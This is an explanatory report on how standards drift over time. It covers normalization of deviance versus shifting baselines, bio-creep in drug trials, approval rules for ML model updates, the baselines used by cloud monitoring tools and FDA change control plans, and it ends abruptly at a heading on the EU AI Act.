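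Most respondents correctly described how each of the three had changed. Their age did not predict how much they knew, but the year they first got to know the area did. The researchers estimated that, other things being equal, someone who had known the area for ten years longer would get about 19 percent more of the questions right. More educated people and those with a greater interest in nature also did better. Using age as a stand-in for experience, as many earlier studies did, is risky because older people in a fast-growing city may have arrived recently.

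Some mistakes had causes other than forgetting. People who got their environmental news from state-run television knew slightly less about the area's past. One woman, citing television reports, wrongly told the researchers that the river had never been seriously polluted in this century.

Many people who had known the area before its recovery began in 2009 said only that it had improved. Gao and colleagues classified this as personal amnesia because it left out the earlier decline. That seems a little harsh, since a resident who arrived in 1990, when the river had 56 species of fish, could reasonably call today's 64 an improvement. But the answer does show how a partial recovery can come to look complete. The number of species has nearly doubled since 2000 but is still 15 below the 1970s figure.

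When a species returns after a long absence, a healthy population can even seem too large. Pauly has observed that Americans who know about Alaska's herds of large animals may not realize that such herds were once common in the rest of the country, and may object to bringing them back. In the conversation Oceana published, the writer George Monbiot makes a similar point about Britain, where he thinks conservationists are protecting a landscape that sheep have stripped of most of its wildlife.

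Grey seals in New England are a good example of a shifting baseline. Massachusetts paid people to kill seals until the 1960s, and very few grey seals were left in US waters when Congress protected them in 1972. Tens of thousands now live around Cape Cod. To people who grew up seeing hardly any, this can look like an invasion, and some local fishers have called for a cull. The fishers also have practical reasons to object, because the seals take fish from their lines and attract great white sharks to the beaches.

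## How do the two accounts differ?

Both processes shift the reference point, but in different ways. NASA's staff reviewed the burned O-rings and signed decisions to fly. The young fishers in the Gulf of California had no such decision to make, because few of them knew what they had lost.

### Point by point

| Point of comparison | Normalization of deviance | Shifting baseline syndrome |
|---|---|---|
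| Where people keep the reference | A written requirement, such as a design specification | Memory and personal experience |
| What changes | Mostly the tolerance | The baseline |
| Whether anyone notices the departure | Yes, and they review and accept it | No, or only the part that happened in their own time |
| What causes the change | Each acceptance becomes a precedent | New people replace older ones, or people forget |
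| What keeps it going | Nothing terrible follows each acceptance | Nobody comes across evidence of the earlier state |
| How long it takes | Years (about four for the O-rings, about twenty for the foam) | A career or a generation, or less when people forget what they saw |
| Remedy | Argue the standard afresh | Restore the record |

The two remedies are not interchangeable. Thiokol's 1985 history of O-ring erosion was the kind of record Pauly would have wanted, but it only made the latest burn look familiar. The reviewers needed someone to ask again why the rings should burn at all. Reconsidering a fishing quota, however, would achieve little without historical records if everyone involved had started work after the big fish disappeared.

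Restoring a record also depends on who kept it. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* points out that most of the surviving medieval accounts of wolves were written by landowners, who had economic reasons to want wolves gone. The shepherds and hunters who lived closest to the animals were usually illiterate.

Writing and memory differ less clearly than the table suggests. A written baseline can be as short-sighted as a remembered one, as the ten-year baseline for the Dogger Bank was. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI development has no mature standard to measure against, so industry practice becomes the baseline. Such a baseline can slip without anyone approving an exception, even if every company writes down its practices.

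Normalization of deviance can also turn into shifting baseline syndrome. The U.S. Army's *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm* quotes a warning that "the correct rule is lost" over time when new staff learn on the job from people who cut corners. The people who first skipped a step knew they were skipping it, but their trainees may think the shortcut is the procedure. Ten years later, an investigator could find no sign that anyone had chosen to skip the step.

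### Signs that someone could check

An investigator with access to an organization's documents and staff could use five checks to tell the processes apart, but first has to establish that things are worse than they were originally.

| Check | Normalization of deviance | Shifting baseline syndrome |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a decision to accept a result outside the original limit | Someone signed and dated one | Results fell outside the limit, but nobody recorded a decision about them |
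| Read the reasons for the latest approval | The approvers relied on an earlier acceptance | The approvers compared the result only with a recent period |
| Find out who last changed the comparison value or the limit | A named person or panel | Nobody in particular, because it changed with the staff or with a rolling time window |
| Ask the approvers to state the original limit from memory | They can, whenever they joined | People who joined later give a worse value, or none |
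| Show the approvers the original figures and ask them to decide again | They already knew the figures and defend the decision | The figures surprise them, and some change their minds |

The O-ring reviews easily pass the first two checks for normalization of deviance. Later reviews relied on earlier ones, and everyone responsible had to sign, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board.

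Sometimes people report a departure from the standard, but nobody decides whether to accept it. Wiig et al., in *How Harnessing Patient Voice Can Identify Drift towards Boundaries of Acceptable Performance*, describe healthcare staff reporting near misses, thin staffing or faulty equipment, and the organization ignoring the reports until the problem becomes normal practice. This differs from shifting baseline syndrome because people noticed the departures, and from what Vaughan found at NASA because nobody formally accepted them.

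Managers may not know an original limit that their colleagues could recite, as may have happened with the debris rule during Columbia's last flight. That would be structural secrecy. If ignorance of the limit depends on people's rank or department, the problem is probably how information travels, but if it depends on when they joined, generational amnesia is more likely.

Showing people the old figures is the most direct check, but people also defend past decisions to avoid embarrassment. Including some qualified colleagues who had no part in the decision would make the check fairer.

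None of these checks shows that an organization is heading for an accident. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a web page comparing several theories of drift, quotes the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who thinks variation in how people work is normally "a drift to success" because people learn to handle uncertainty through it. An organization may have good grounds for relaxing a limit, such as new tests. The reasons written on the approval should show whether it had such grounds or only a precedent.

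### Three related ideas

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as moving within a space bounded by financial failure, unacceptable workload and loss of safety. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier methods, so work tends to migrate toward the safety boundary. The reference point is a real limit that people cannot see clearly, and their behaviour moves relative to it. They often don't notice, because hazardous systems have several layers of defence and breaching one has no visible effect. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge, for example, different people had made separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers and schedules, and none of them could easily see the combined risk. Rasmussen proposed making the boundary visible and letting people learn to cope near it. He doubted that a wider safety margin alone would work, because people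 would adapt and use it up. In his account the standard itself need not change, though a later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, describes pressures that make the boundary of acceptable performance drift too.

In *Friendly Fire*, Snook, a US Army officer, defines practical drift as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". The book tries to explain why two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people on board. After almost two years, investigators had found no obvious culprit. The written rule stays the same while daily practice moves away from it. People keep doing what seems to work, without any formal review, and repetition makes it seem legitimate. This suggests regularly comparing procedures with what staff do and correcting whichever is wrong. Clinicians and firefighters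 who skip safety checks fit this description better than they fit Vaughan's.

The broadest of these ideas is drift into failure. *Drifting into failure*, by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2013), lists five features: competition for scarce resources, small steps, sensitivity to small differences in starting conditions, technology that is hard to control, and protective bodies, such as regulators, that unintentionally contribute to the problem. Dekker treats normalization of deviance as one ingredient and mentions staff changes among the things that hide drift. In his account, the reference point is a set of rules that people constantly renegotiate. Drift continues because managers can easily measure the money a decision saves but not the resulting loss of safety. The process can take decades, and the remedy is to study ordinary work as well as failures. The theory's breadth makes it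 hard to test, because most organizations face competition and change in small steps, including those that never have a serious accident.

Dekker's best example contains several kinds of drift at once. In 2000, Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed into the Pacific after a screw mechanism that adjusted its tail wore out and failed. *Why we need new accident models* traces how the maintenance schedule had loosened. In the mid-1960s the manufacturer recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval had reached 700 hours by 1985, 1,000 by 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 a new schedule called for greasing every eight months, which for Alaska meant about 2,550 hours. The interval between checks for wear also grew, from a recommended 3,600 hours to about 9,550.

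Committees approved these changes, the regulator agreed to them, and each extension started from the last one. That is close to normalization of deviance. But nobody required mechanics to record the wear they measured, so the airline had no history that could have revealed a trend. Gaps like this allow baselines to shift. The recovered screw also showed no evidence of adequate greasing at the last scheduled interval, and may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. If so, practice had drifted even from the loosened rule. Reviewing the official interval would not have fixed the missing records or the missed greasing.

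All of these accounts assume that nobody is trying to cause the decline. *Rasmussen and practical drift* distinguishes them from deliberate incrementalism, in which someone who wants a large change divides it into small steps so that opponents won't notice. The approval records could look much the same in both cases, so an investigator would need evidence of a plan, such as internal messages.

### When standards become stricter

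Standards can also tighten. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people can start counting more things as a problem when the problem becomes rarer.

In one of their seven experiments, 48 Harvard students looked at 800 computer-generated faces, each for half a second, and judged whether each person was a threat. The faces came from a series of 60 that other people had rated from not very threatening to very threatening. For some students, half the faces came from the threatening end throughout. For the rest, the share was 50 percent for the first 200 faces, then fell in steps to 6 percent and stayed there from the 351st face onwards. As threatening faces became rare, these students began to identify as threats some faces they would earlier have called harmless. The other group's judgments stayed the same.

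In another experiment, 84 students approved or rejected 240 proposals for scientific studies. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 percent, the students became more likely to reject ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would make them itch.

The other five experiments used dots that ranged from purple to blue. As blue dots became rarer, students called more of the purplish ones blue. This happened even when the researchers told them blue dots would become rarer, or made the change suddenly. Asking students to be consistent did not prevent the shift either. When the researchers also offered $10 to the five most consistent students, the shift was smaller but did not disappear.

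The effect also worked in reverse. When the share of blue dots rose from 6 to 50 percent, students called fewer borderline dots blue. If people judge misconduct the same way, they would overlook more borderline cases as misconduct became common, even without a precedent, a lucky escape or a change of staff. But Levari and colleagues tested this direction only with dots, and on only 22 students.

This process differs from both Vaughan's and Pauly's. The reference seems to come from the examples people have just seen, and it can shift within a single sitting. It probably matters most for standards that people apply by judgment, such as whether a message is abusive. An engineer who measures a burn as 0.040 inches deep will get the same number however many other burns there have been, but may still change their mind about whether that depth is acceptable.

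Rarity can have the opposite effect when people search for something. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in a large body of research, mostly on visual search, people miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare. They become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page nominating the 2018 experiments for replication, calls their effect robust but asks for new data, ideally from laboratories. For now, it would be unwise to assume that reviewers will become either stricter or more lenient as a problem gets rarer.

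A drift toward strictness can hide an improvement. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 messages a month, and the number of abusive ones falls from 500 to 60. At first the reviewers flag only the 500 abusive messages. Later they flag all 60 abusive messages and a tenth of the 940 harmless ones, for a total of 154. Reported cases fall by only 69 percent, although abuse has fallen by 88 percent.

The monthly count alone isn't enough to show this, because it mixes changes in the messages with changes in how reviewers judge them. An organization could separate the two by saving a fixed set of old messages and occasionally slipping them in among the new ones. The reviewers' standard has become stricter if they now flag old messages they used to pass, and looser if they do the reverse.

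## How can a series of acceptable updates add up to an unacceptable change?

Alaska Airlines' greasing interval grew about sevenfold in three decades, although no recorded extension more than doubled it. Any rule that judges each change only against the previous one can allow a large total change in this way.

### Adding up the margins

Suppose a team accepts a new version of a model whenever its score is no more than $e$ below that of the version it replaces. One update can cost up to $e$, two can cost up to $2e$, and so on:

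$$\text{largest total loss after } n \text{ updates} = n \times e$$

For example, suppose a model catches 95 percent of harmful messages and is updated every month. If each update is allowed to score up to 2 percentage points lower than the previous version, the model could catch only 71 percent after a year, even though every update passed.

This is the worst case. The actual result depends on whether the updates tend to push the score in one direction. The table assumes that each update changes the score by 0.2 points.

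| Pattern | Total change | After 25 updates | After 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every update loses 0.2 | Grows with $n$ | −5 points | −20 points |
| Gains and losses are equally likely | Typically grows with $\sqrt{n}$ | About 1 point either way | About 2 points either way |
| Every update gains 0.2 | Grows with $n$ | +5 points | +20 points |

Random changes matter much less because they partly cancel out. A margin also raises the average change by screening out the worst updates. Suppose changes are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. If the team rejects every drop of more than 1 point, the updates it accepts will improve the score by about 0.29 points on average. A large loss therefore usually requires steady downward pressure on the score, such as a push to make each version cheaper to run.

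### Comparing today with the recent past

A monitor can miss a steady decline even if nobody updates the model. Suppose an error rate starts at $x_0$ and rises by $d$ in each period, and the monitor compares the current rate with the rate $L$ periods ago. At time $t$, the difference is:

$$(x_0 + dt) - (x_0 + d(t - L)) = dL$$

Because the time $t$ cancels out, the monitor measures the same difference, $dL$, in the tenth year as in the first, even though the total rise, $dt$, keeps growing. If $dL$ is below the alarm threshold, the alarm never goes off.

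Suppose the error rate rises by 0.1 points a week, and an alarm goes off if the rate is more than 1 point higher than it was four weeks earlier. The monitor measures a rise of 0.4 points every week, so the alarm doesn't go off, even though the error rate climbs by 5.2 points in a year. If the monitor compared each week's rate with the starting rate instead, the alarm would go off after 11 weeks.

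Many monitors compare the latest value with an average of the previous $L$ periods, which smooths out noise. Averaging makes slow drift even harder to detect, because the difference shrinks to $d(L+1)/2$, or 0.25 points in the example.

The four-week comparison can miss drift as fast as the threshold divided by $L$, which is 0.25 points a week, or 13 points a year. Looking back 26 weeks would cut this to 2 points a year. But a team that resets its baseline at every update can't look back further than the last update, so frequent updates shorten the period it can compare.

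### Bio-creep in drug trials

Medical statisticians worried about this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. When a serious illness already has an effective treatment, it is usually unethical to give patients a placebo, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. The new drug may be worth having even if it works slightly less well, perhaps because it is safer or easier to take. Researchers therefore set a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss of effectiveness they will accept relative to the existing drug. The new drug passes if they can be confident that the true loss is smaller than the margin.

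Bio-creep is the gradual loss of effectiveness that can occur when researchers test each new drug only against the last approved one. D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003), in *Non-inferiority trials*, describe how this could continue until the approved drugs are no better than a placebo. They consider it a real possibility but "easy to address" by always comparing new drugs with the best one available.

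Wide margins make it more likely that a worse drug will pass, but narrow ones require larger trials. *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2008) considers a standard antibiotic that cures 80 percent of patients. A new antibiotic that truly cures only 70 percent would have an 18 percent chance of passing a 300-patient trial with a 15-point margin. Cutting the margin to 10 points would more than double the number of patients needed to reliably approve an equally good drug.

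Fleming's main example is a series of antifungal drugs. Regulators approved the first after trials with fewer than 100 patients. The second matched it, with a success rate of 49 percent. The third, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7 percent of patients, compared with 30.1 percent for the second. In 2001, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found this evidence inadequate. Creep didn't happen in this case, but with a margin of 15 or 20 points, voriconazole could have passed and become the comparator for a fourth drug.

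Results are also hard to compare across trials. The second drug's success rate fell from 49 to 30 percent between its two trials, at least partly because the researchers defined a persistent fever differently.

*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) used simulations to estimate how often creep would occur. Each simulated series began with an effective drug that had beaten a placebo, and ten trials of new drugs followed. A new drug passed if it appeared to keep at least half of its comparator's benefit. The comparator was usually the approved drug with the best estimated effect. Each set of conditions was simulated 1,000 times.

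Creep was rare when each drug's effectiveness stayed the same across trials. A drug with little or no benefit was then approved in at most 6 percent of the series. But when the share of patients who could respond to the drugs fell steadily from 95 to 45 percent, this figure rose to as much as 16 percent. It reached 48 percent in the worst case, when the analysis also left out the uncertainty about how well the comparator worked.

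These results only partly support D'Agostino and colleagues' remedy. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also tried picking the comparator that would be easiest for a useless drug to match, and creep was about as rare. The first trial mattered more than the choice of comparator. Series in which an ineffective drug was eventually approved had usually started with an overestimate of the first drug's benefit, which made later drugs look better too.

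Their method may also make changing conditions look more dangerous than they would be in some real trials. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) notes that the traditional version of this method is reliable only if the comparator's effect stays constant, whereas a fixed margin can tolerate some change. But real trials also have problems that the simulations left out. One is that some patients switch to the other treatment, which makes the two groups look more alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if just 10 percent of patients switch, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior drug can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent.

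Creep can also affect medical devices and treatment schedules. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises this concern about heart stents and valves that manufacturers test only against the previous generation. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* describes how researchers could keep shortening a course of treatment, using the last approved length as the comparator each time. It proposes testing all the lengths in one trial.

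### From drugs to model updates

A company can update software much faster than it can develop a drug, so losses can build up faster. In *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied this risk for models that help diagnose patients. They measured each model's sensitivity, the share of sick people it correctly identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears.

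Their update rule has two parts. Compared with a reference model, the new version must:

- score no more than $e$ lower on any measure, and
- score higher on at least one.

If $m_k$ is the score on measure $k$, the new version $f'$ is an acceptable replacement for $f$ when

$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f) - e \ \text{ for every } k, \quad \text{and} \quad m_k(f') > m_k(f) \ \text{ for at least one } k.$$

A developer can satisfy the second part without making overall progress by trading one measure against the other. In one simulation, Feng and colleagues set $e$ at 0.05 and had the developer propose updates that each lowered one measure by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, with the measures swapping roles each time. The table applies these steps to an illustrative model that starts at 0.90 on both measures. It assumes that the team knows every score exactly and approves every update that passes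 against the last version.

| Update | Sensitivity | Specificity | Against the last version | Against the first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9000 | 0.9000 | | |
| 1 | 0.8750 | 0.9125 | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | 0.8875 | 0.8875 | Passes | Fails |
| 3 | 0.8625 | 0.9000 | Passes | Fails |
| 4 | 0.8750 | 0.8750 | Passes | Fails |
| 20 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 | Passes | Fails |

Each pair of updates lowers both measures by 0.0125, so after 20 updates both have fallen to 0.775. The first version missed 100 of every 1,000 sick patients, and the latest one misses 225. More precise testing would not help, because every update satisfies the rule. Comparing each update with the first version would stop the decline at the second update, when both measures are below their starting values.

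A developer could do even worse under this rule by alternating which measure loses the full 0.05 and which makes a tiny gain. Both scores would then drop by almost 0.5 in 20 updates. The requirement to improve something also gets weaker as the number of measures grows. With ten measures, each one could lose the full margin in nine updates out of ten.

### Which earlier model should the team compare with?

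Feng and colleagues compared several approval policies on simulated patient data, using statistical tests instead of exact scores. Two required a new version to pass a test against every model approved so far. The stricter one also capped the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 in any window of 15 periods. The other relaxed its limit when a new version proved clearly better than earlier ones.

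The table shows the average of the two final scores in two simulations, with figures from an earlier version of the paper, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019). In the first simulation, the proposed updates got worse in the alternating way described above. In the second, they improved for 15 periods, then alternately worsened and improved for ten periods at a time.

| New version compared with | Worsening updates (started at 0.79) | Up-and-down updates (started at 0.70) |
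|---|---|---|
| Last approved model | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| First model | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All earlier approved models (strict limit) | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Nothing (approve every update) | No better than guessing | 0.71 |
| Nothing (never update) | 0.79 | 0.70 |

In the first simulation, comparing each proposed update with the last approved model led to bio-creep. This policy approved only about nine updates in 200 periods, because small gains are hard to confirm statistically, but those updates together lowered the score by about 0.07. The other tested policies approved about one update each and lost very little.

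The second simulation nearly reversed the ranking. Once the models had improved, a new version could be much worse than the one in use and still look good beside the first model. The policy of comparing updates with the first model therefore approved about 42 updates in 100 periods, including many bad ones. It did worst of all the policies that involved testing. It finished above the starting score, but with only half the improvement that the last-model policy kept.

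Comparing with the last approved model probably worked well here because sensitivity and specificity appear to have risen and fallen together. A worse version failed because it had no gain on one measure to offset its loss on the other. A team that doesn't know whether its updates will trade one measure for the other can't rely on the same comparison.

Comparing each new version with all earlier approved models protects against both problems. If the scores are exact, no approved version can fall more than $e$ below the best score that any earlier approved model reached on a measure, however many updates there are. The minimum acceptable score also rises as the models improve.

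The strict policy slows progress. In another simulation, where every proposed update was a large improvement, approving everything gave an average score of 0.79 over 20 periods, compared with 0.75 under the strict policy. Part of the delay comes from guarding against unacceptable updates that pass by luck. If 20 unacceptable updates each have a 5 percent chance of passing, and the results are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one gets through. A team that wants to keep this risk low has to demand stronger evidence for each update. Feng and colleagues acknowledged that their two policies of this kind could not control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggested that, rather than relying on a fully automatic approach, experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between.

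### When the world changes too

Most of these simulations assume that the patient population stays the same, that the monitoring data represent it, and that someone can find out each patient's true condition. Feng and colleagues tested the first assumption by making the models' performance rise and fall over time. Their strict policy still worked if a bad update looked bad throughout. It failed if bad updates sometimes looked better than the current model. In that case it ended with a score of 0.63, while keeping the first model would have given 0.77.

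A later paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), dropped the assumption of a constant population. No fixed approval policy did best in all four simulated settings. Refusing all updates was not safe either. A model trained on Yelp reviews from January 2008 to predict their star ratings was off by about 0.85 stars at first, but by 1.15 stars later in the ten-year dataset. A team that compared new versions only with this model's current performance would be using a standard that had dropped, so it would also need the model's original score.

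Feng's alternative tries several approval policies at once and gives more weight to those that have recently worked well. It can also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. This keeps the average loss within a set margin of that penalty, as long as the population does not change too much from one period to the next. The penalty serves as a reference point that stays the same when the models change.

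The 2021 policies test each update on data collected after the developer proposed it, but good medical data are scarce. If a team keeps reusing the same test set, the developer can gradually learn what passes, and the scores become too optimistic. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) limit the developer's feedback to whether each update passed. The developer can still choose the next update based on the results so far, so ten updates create 1,023 possible tests. Dividing a 5 percent error allowance equally among them would leave about 0.005 percent for each, which would block many good updates. Their method instead passes the allowance from approved updates on to later ones. In their experiments, it approved substantially more good updates while keeping errors under control.

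Both of these later methods still need correct answers to test against, and those can be hard to get even in medicine. One example in the 2021 paper is a blood test for early cancer, which its developer checks against doctors' diagnoses over the next 30 months. The test result could affect what patients and doctors do during that time, and therefore which cancers they find.

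## What do monitoring tools and regulators compare an updated model with?

In Feng and colleagues' simulations, a series of updates could improve a model or slowly make it worse, depending largely on what each update was compared with. Software vendors influence the choice of comparison through the default settings of their monitoring tools, and regulators restrict it for medical devices and some other products.

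### Amazon SageMaker

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google sell cloud services for training, deploying and monitoring models. Their monitors mostly handle tabular data, such as loan applications, and compare recent production data (what the deployed model receives and predicts) with a reference dataset. The reference can be the model's training data, which stays the same until someone retrains the model, or earlier production data, which can change daily.

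AWS's *Create a Baseline*, a guide to the monitor in Amazon SageMaker, describes the training dataset as "usually a good baseline". The monitor calculates statistics for each column of the data and suggests constraints that later data should meet.

When a team retrains the model, it has to decide what to do with the old constraints. According to AWS's *Baseline calculation, drift detection and lifecycle with ClarifyCheck and QualityCheck steps*, SageMaker's automated training pipeline calculates a new baseline on every run, and two settings control what happens next.

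| Check against the old baseline? | Register the new baseline? | AWS's example of when to use this | Baseline for the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Regular retraining | Old |
| Yes | Yes | Regular retraining, when the team wants to refresh the baseline | New |
| No | No | Retraining after the monitor detected a violation | Old |
| No | Yes | The first run, or retraining after a violation | New |

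A team that always chooses the top row keeps its original baseline, because it carries that baseline forward from each version to the next. If it always chooses the second row instead, it tests each version only against the previous one, which is how bio-creep happens.

Choosing the bottom row after a violation is much like pressing the reset button on a car with a soft tyre. The team skips the check against the old baseline, and the new data become the standard. This can be the right choice if, for example, a shop's customers have changed for good, because a model retrained on the new customers may keep failing a check based on the old ones. But the settings work the same way if a broken data feed caused the violation, so someone needs to find the cause first.

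If the check is on and the new version fails, the pipeline stops without registering it. If the version passes and someone approves it, the baseline registered with it becomes the default for the next run, so the same approval also sets the standard for the version after it. AWS also lets a team supply its own baseline, which overrides the registered one, so the team could keep using the first baseline indefinitely.

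AWS stopped accepting new customers for this monitor on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics*, though existing customers can keep using it. The open-source replacements described in AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* also use training data as the reference, but their default alert thresholds differ. One sends an alert when more than 30 percent of a model's input features have drifted, and another when more than 5 percent have. For a model with 20 features, the first would send an alert once seven had drifted and the second once two had. AWS expects customers to adjust these thresholds.

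The replacements also have fixed minimum scores, such as 80 percent for accuracy. These stay the same when the model changes, unless someone edits them. But a model that started at 95 percent accuracy could lose 15 points without triggering that alert.

### Azure and Vertex AI

Microsoft's *Monitor the performance of models deployed to production* describes a default setup in which Azure Machine Learning compares new production data with recent production data. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* instead recommends training data "for more meaningful comparison" of a model's inputs, and validation data for its predictions. Microsoft probably chose the default for convenience, because Azure collects production data automatically, whereas users have to tell it where their training data are.

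The baseline in an older Azure tool was usually the training dataset. Microsoft's advice on switching to the new monitor gives recent production data as the equivalent. A team that follows this advice exactly replaces a fixed reference with a moving one.

In Microsoft's example, a monitor that runs on 31 January compares the previous seven days with the 24 days before them, 1 to 24 January. If this reference period rolls forward, a run on 28 February will use the 24 days ending on 21 February, and none of the original reference days will remain. Users can prevent this by setting fixed start and end dates for the reference period.

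A moving reference can also widen the range of values a check accepts. One of Azure's data-quality checks counts values outside the acceptable range, which for numbers runs from the lowest to the highest value in the reference data. In Microsoft's example, the reference temperatures run from 37 to 77, and 10 of 100 new readings fall outside that range, so the check reports 10 percent. If those ten readings were all 90 and became part of the reference data, the range would extend to 90, and later readings of 90 would count as normal. NASA's reviewers did much the same when they passed burned O-rings as "within experience base", but the software widens the range without anyone reviewing it.

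Setting up an Azure monitor requires an Owner or Contributor role in the customer's workspace, or a custom role with the right permissions. By default, alerts go to the person who set up the monitor, so the same employee can choose the baseline, receive the alerts and decide whether they matter.

Google's Vertex AI, called Agent Platform on some newer Google pages, has two versions of its monitor. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring*, the established version calculates the baseline when a user creates a monitoring job and recalculates it only if the user updates the job's training dataset. The baseline can be the training data or, if those are unavailable, past production data.

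Google Cloud's *Set up model monitoring* explains that the newer version of its monitoring tool, which is still labeled a preview, ties each monitor to a single version of a model. A team that registers a retrained model as a new version must therefore create a new monitor and choose its baseline again. The team can reuse the old reference data, but only if someone remembers to. Users can also override the monitor's default baseline for any job.

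The sample code for scheduled monitoring in Google Cloud's *Run monitoring jobs* compares data from the last 24 hours with data from the 24 hours before that. Like the four-week comparison of error rates, this can miss slow drift indefinitely. Google's setup guide includes a sample threshold of 0.1 for the largest change in any one category's share of the data. If the share of requests from one country rose by 1 percentage point a day, the daily comparison would show a change of 0.01 every time and never reach the threshold.

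For chatbots and other generative AI, Azure has a preview feature that uses no reference dataset. A GPT model helps grade the answers for qualities such as relevance and fluency, and the customer sets the minimum scores. Updating the chatbot doesn't change those minimums, but replacing the grading model could raise or lower the scores even if the chatbot had not changed.

### Medical devices in the United States

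The FDA, which regulates medical devices, is more specific about what an updated model is compared with. Manufacturers generally need its permission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let them submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes they intend to make, how they will test each one, and the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, they can make those changes without asking again.

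FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the latest guidance on these plans for AI devices. It replaced a version from December 2024 and covers all three main routes to the US market. Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that it also explains when a change still needs a new application.

In the December 2024 version of its guidance, the FDA recommended testing each modified device against both the original device and the last modified one. Suppose the original device detects 80 percent of cases, and a plan allows a new version to score up to 5 percentage points below either comparator. No version that passes can then score below 75 percent, however many updates follow.

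However, the two comparisons do not stop later updates from undoing improvements. If updates first raise the score to 90, later versions could score 86, 82 and 78, and all of them would pass, because each is 4 points below the one before and none is more than 5 points below the original. Feng and colleagues' stricter policy, which compares each version with every earlier approved one, would reject the version that scored 82 because it is 8 points below the earlier 90.

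The 5-point margin is only an illustration. Manufacturers propose their own acceptance criteria, and the FDA reviews them before any updates take place. If a version fails its test and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problem, the manufacturer must record the failure and abandon the change. It may repeat the test if it finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. Retesting is sensible when the cause was a corrupted file, but allowing it also gives manufacturers a reason to look for an outside cause. Marshall's managers identified such a cause in 1985, when they attributed the worst O-ring burn to a faulty leak check.

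The test data can change too. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that the results reflect current patients. The original device's score from five years ago may then not be comparable with a new version's score. For a fair comparison, the manufacturer would need to run the original model on the new data, which means keeping a working copy of it. The quality rules in force in December 2024 required manufacturers to keep records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after its release. The FDA describes the rules that replaced most of them in February 2026 as substantially similar. But a manufacturer could keep records of how the original model performed without keeping a copy that still runs.

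Some plans allow a device to adapt to individual hospitals. The "last modified version" may then differ between hospitals, and the original may be the only version they all share.

Unlike a SageMaker customer, a manufacturer normally cannot change the standard by itself. It can update the device under the plan, but changing the plan generally requires a new application. An authorized plan is binding even though the guidance is not, and a manufacturer that departs from the plan may be selling the device illegally.

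The FDA also wants manufacturers to assess each change and the changes' "collective impact", according to its slides on the 2025 guidance. Manufacturers write this assessment before making the changes, so it only forecasts their effects. If a manufacturer later applies for a change outside the plan, the FDA asks for a summary of the updates already made but does not intend to review them again, according to the December 2024 version of the guidance.

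The FDA expects manufacturers to track a device's safety and effectiveness after release as they make changes under a plan, and the plan should describe how. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comments on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, including how to detect declines, but it did not set a standard baseline.

### Chains of equivalent devices

Many medical devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The new device can use different technology if this raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Once cleared, it can serve as a predicate for the next device, so a chain can form in which each device has been compared only with a recent one.

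The law on change control plans partly limits this. Suppose the FDA clears device A with a plan, and the manufacturer updates it to A2 under that plan. A competitor seeking clearance for device B must compare B with A, even if hospitals now use A2. The statute sets this rule, so the FDA cannot remove it by revising its guidance. But if A2 later gets its own clearance, it can become a predicate too.

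The rule prevents an update that the FDA has not separately reviewed from becoming the standard for other devices. This is useful if the update (A2) is worse than the original (A), but if A2 is better, another device (B) only has to match the older, weaker version.

*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) traced the predicates of AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third of these devices had an immediate predicate that did not use AI. In radiology, the task the AI performed often changed along the chain. The researchers thought this raised safety concerns, although they found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself.

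These chains show that the comparator can change a great deal, but they don't show that the devices got worse. Finding that out would require testing the oldest and newest devices in a chain on the same patients, which may not be possible where the task has changed. The low number of recalls is only mildly reassuring, because a slow loss of accuracy is much harder to notice than a breakdown.

### The EU AI Act

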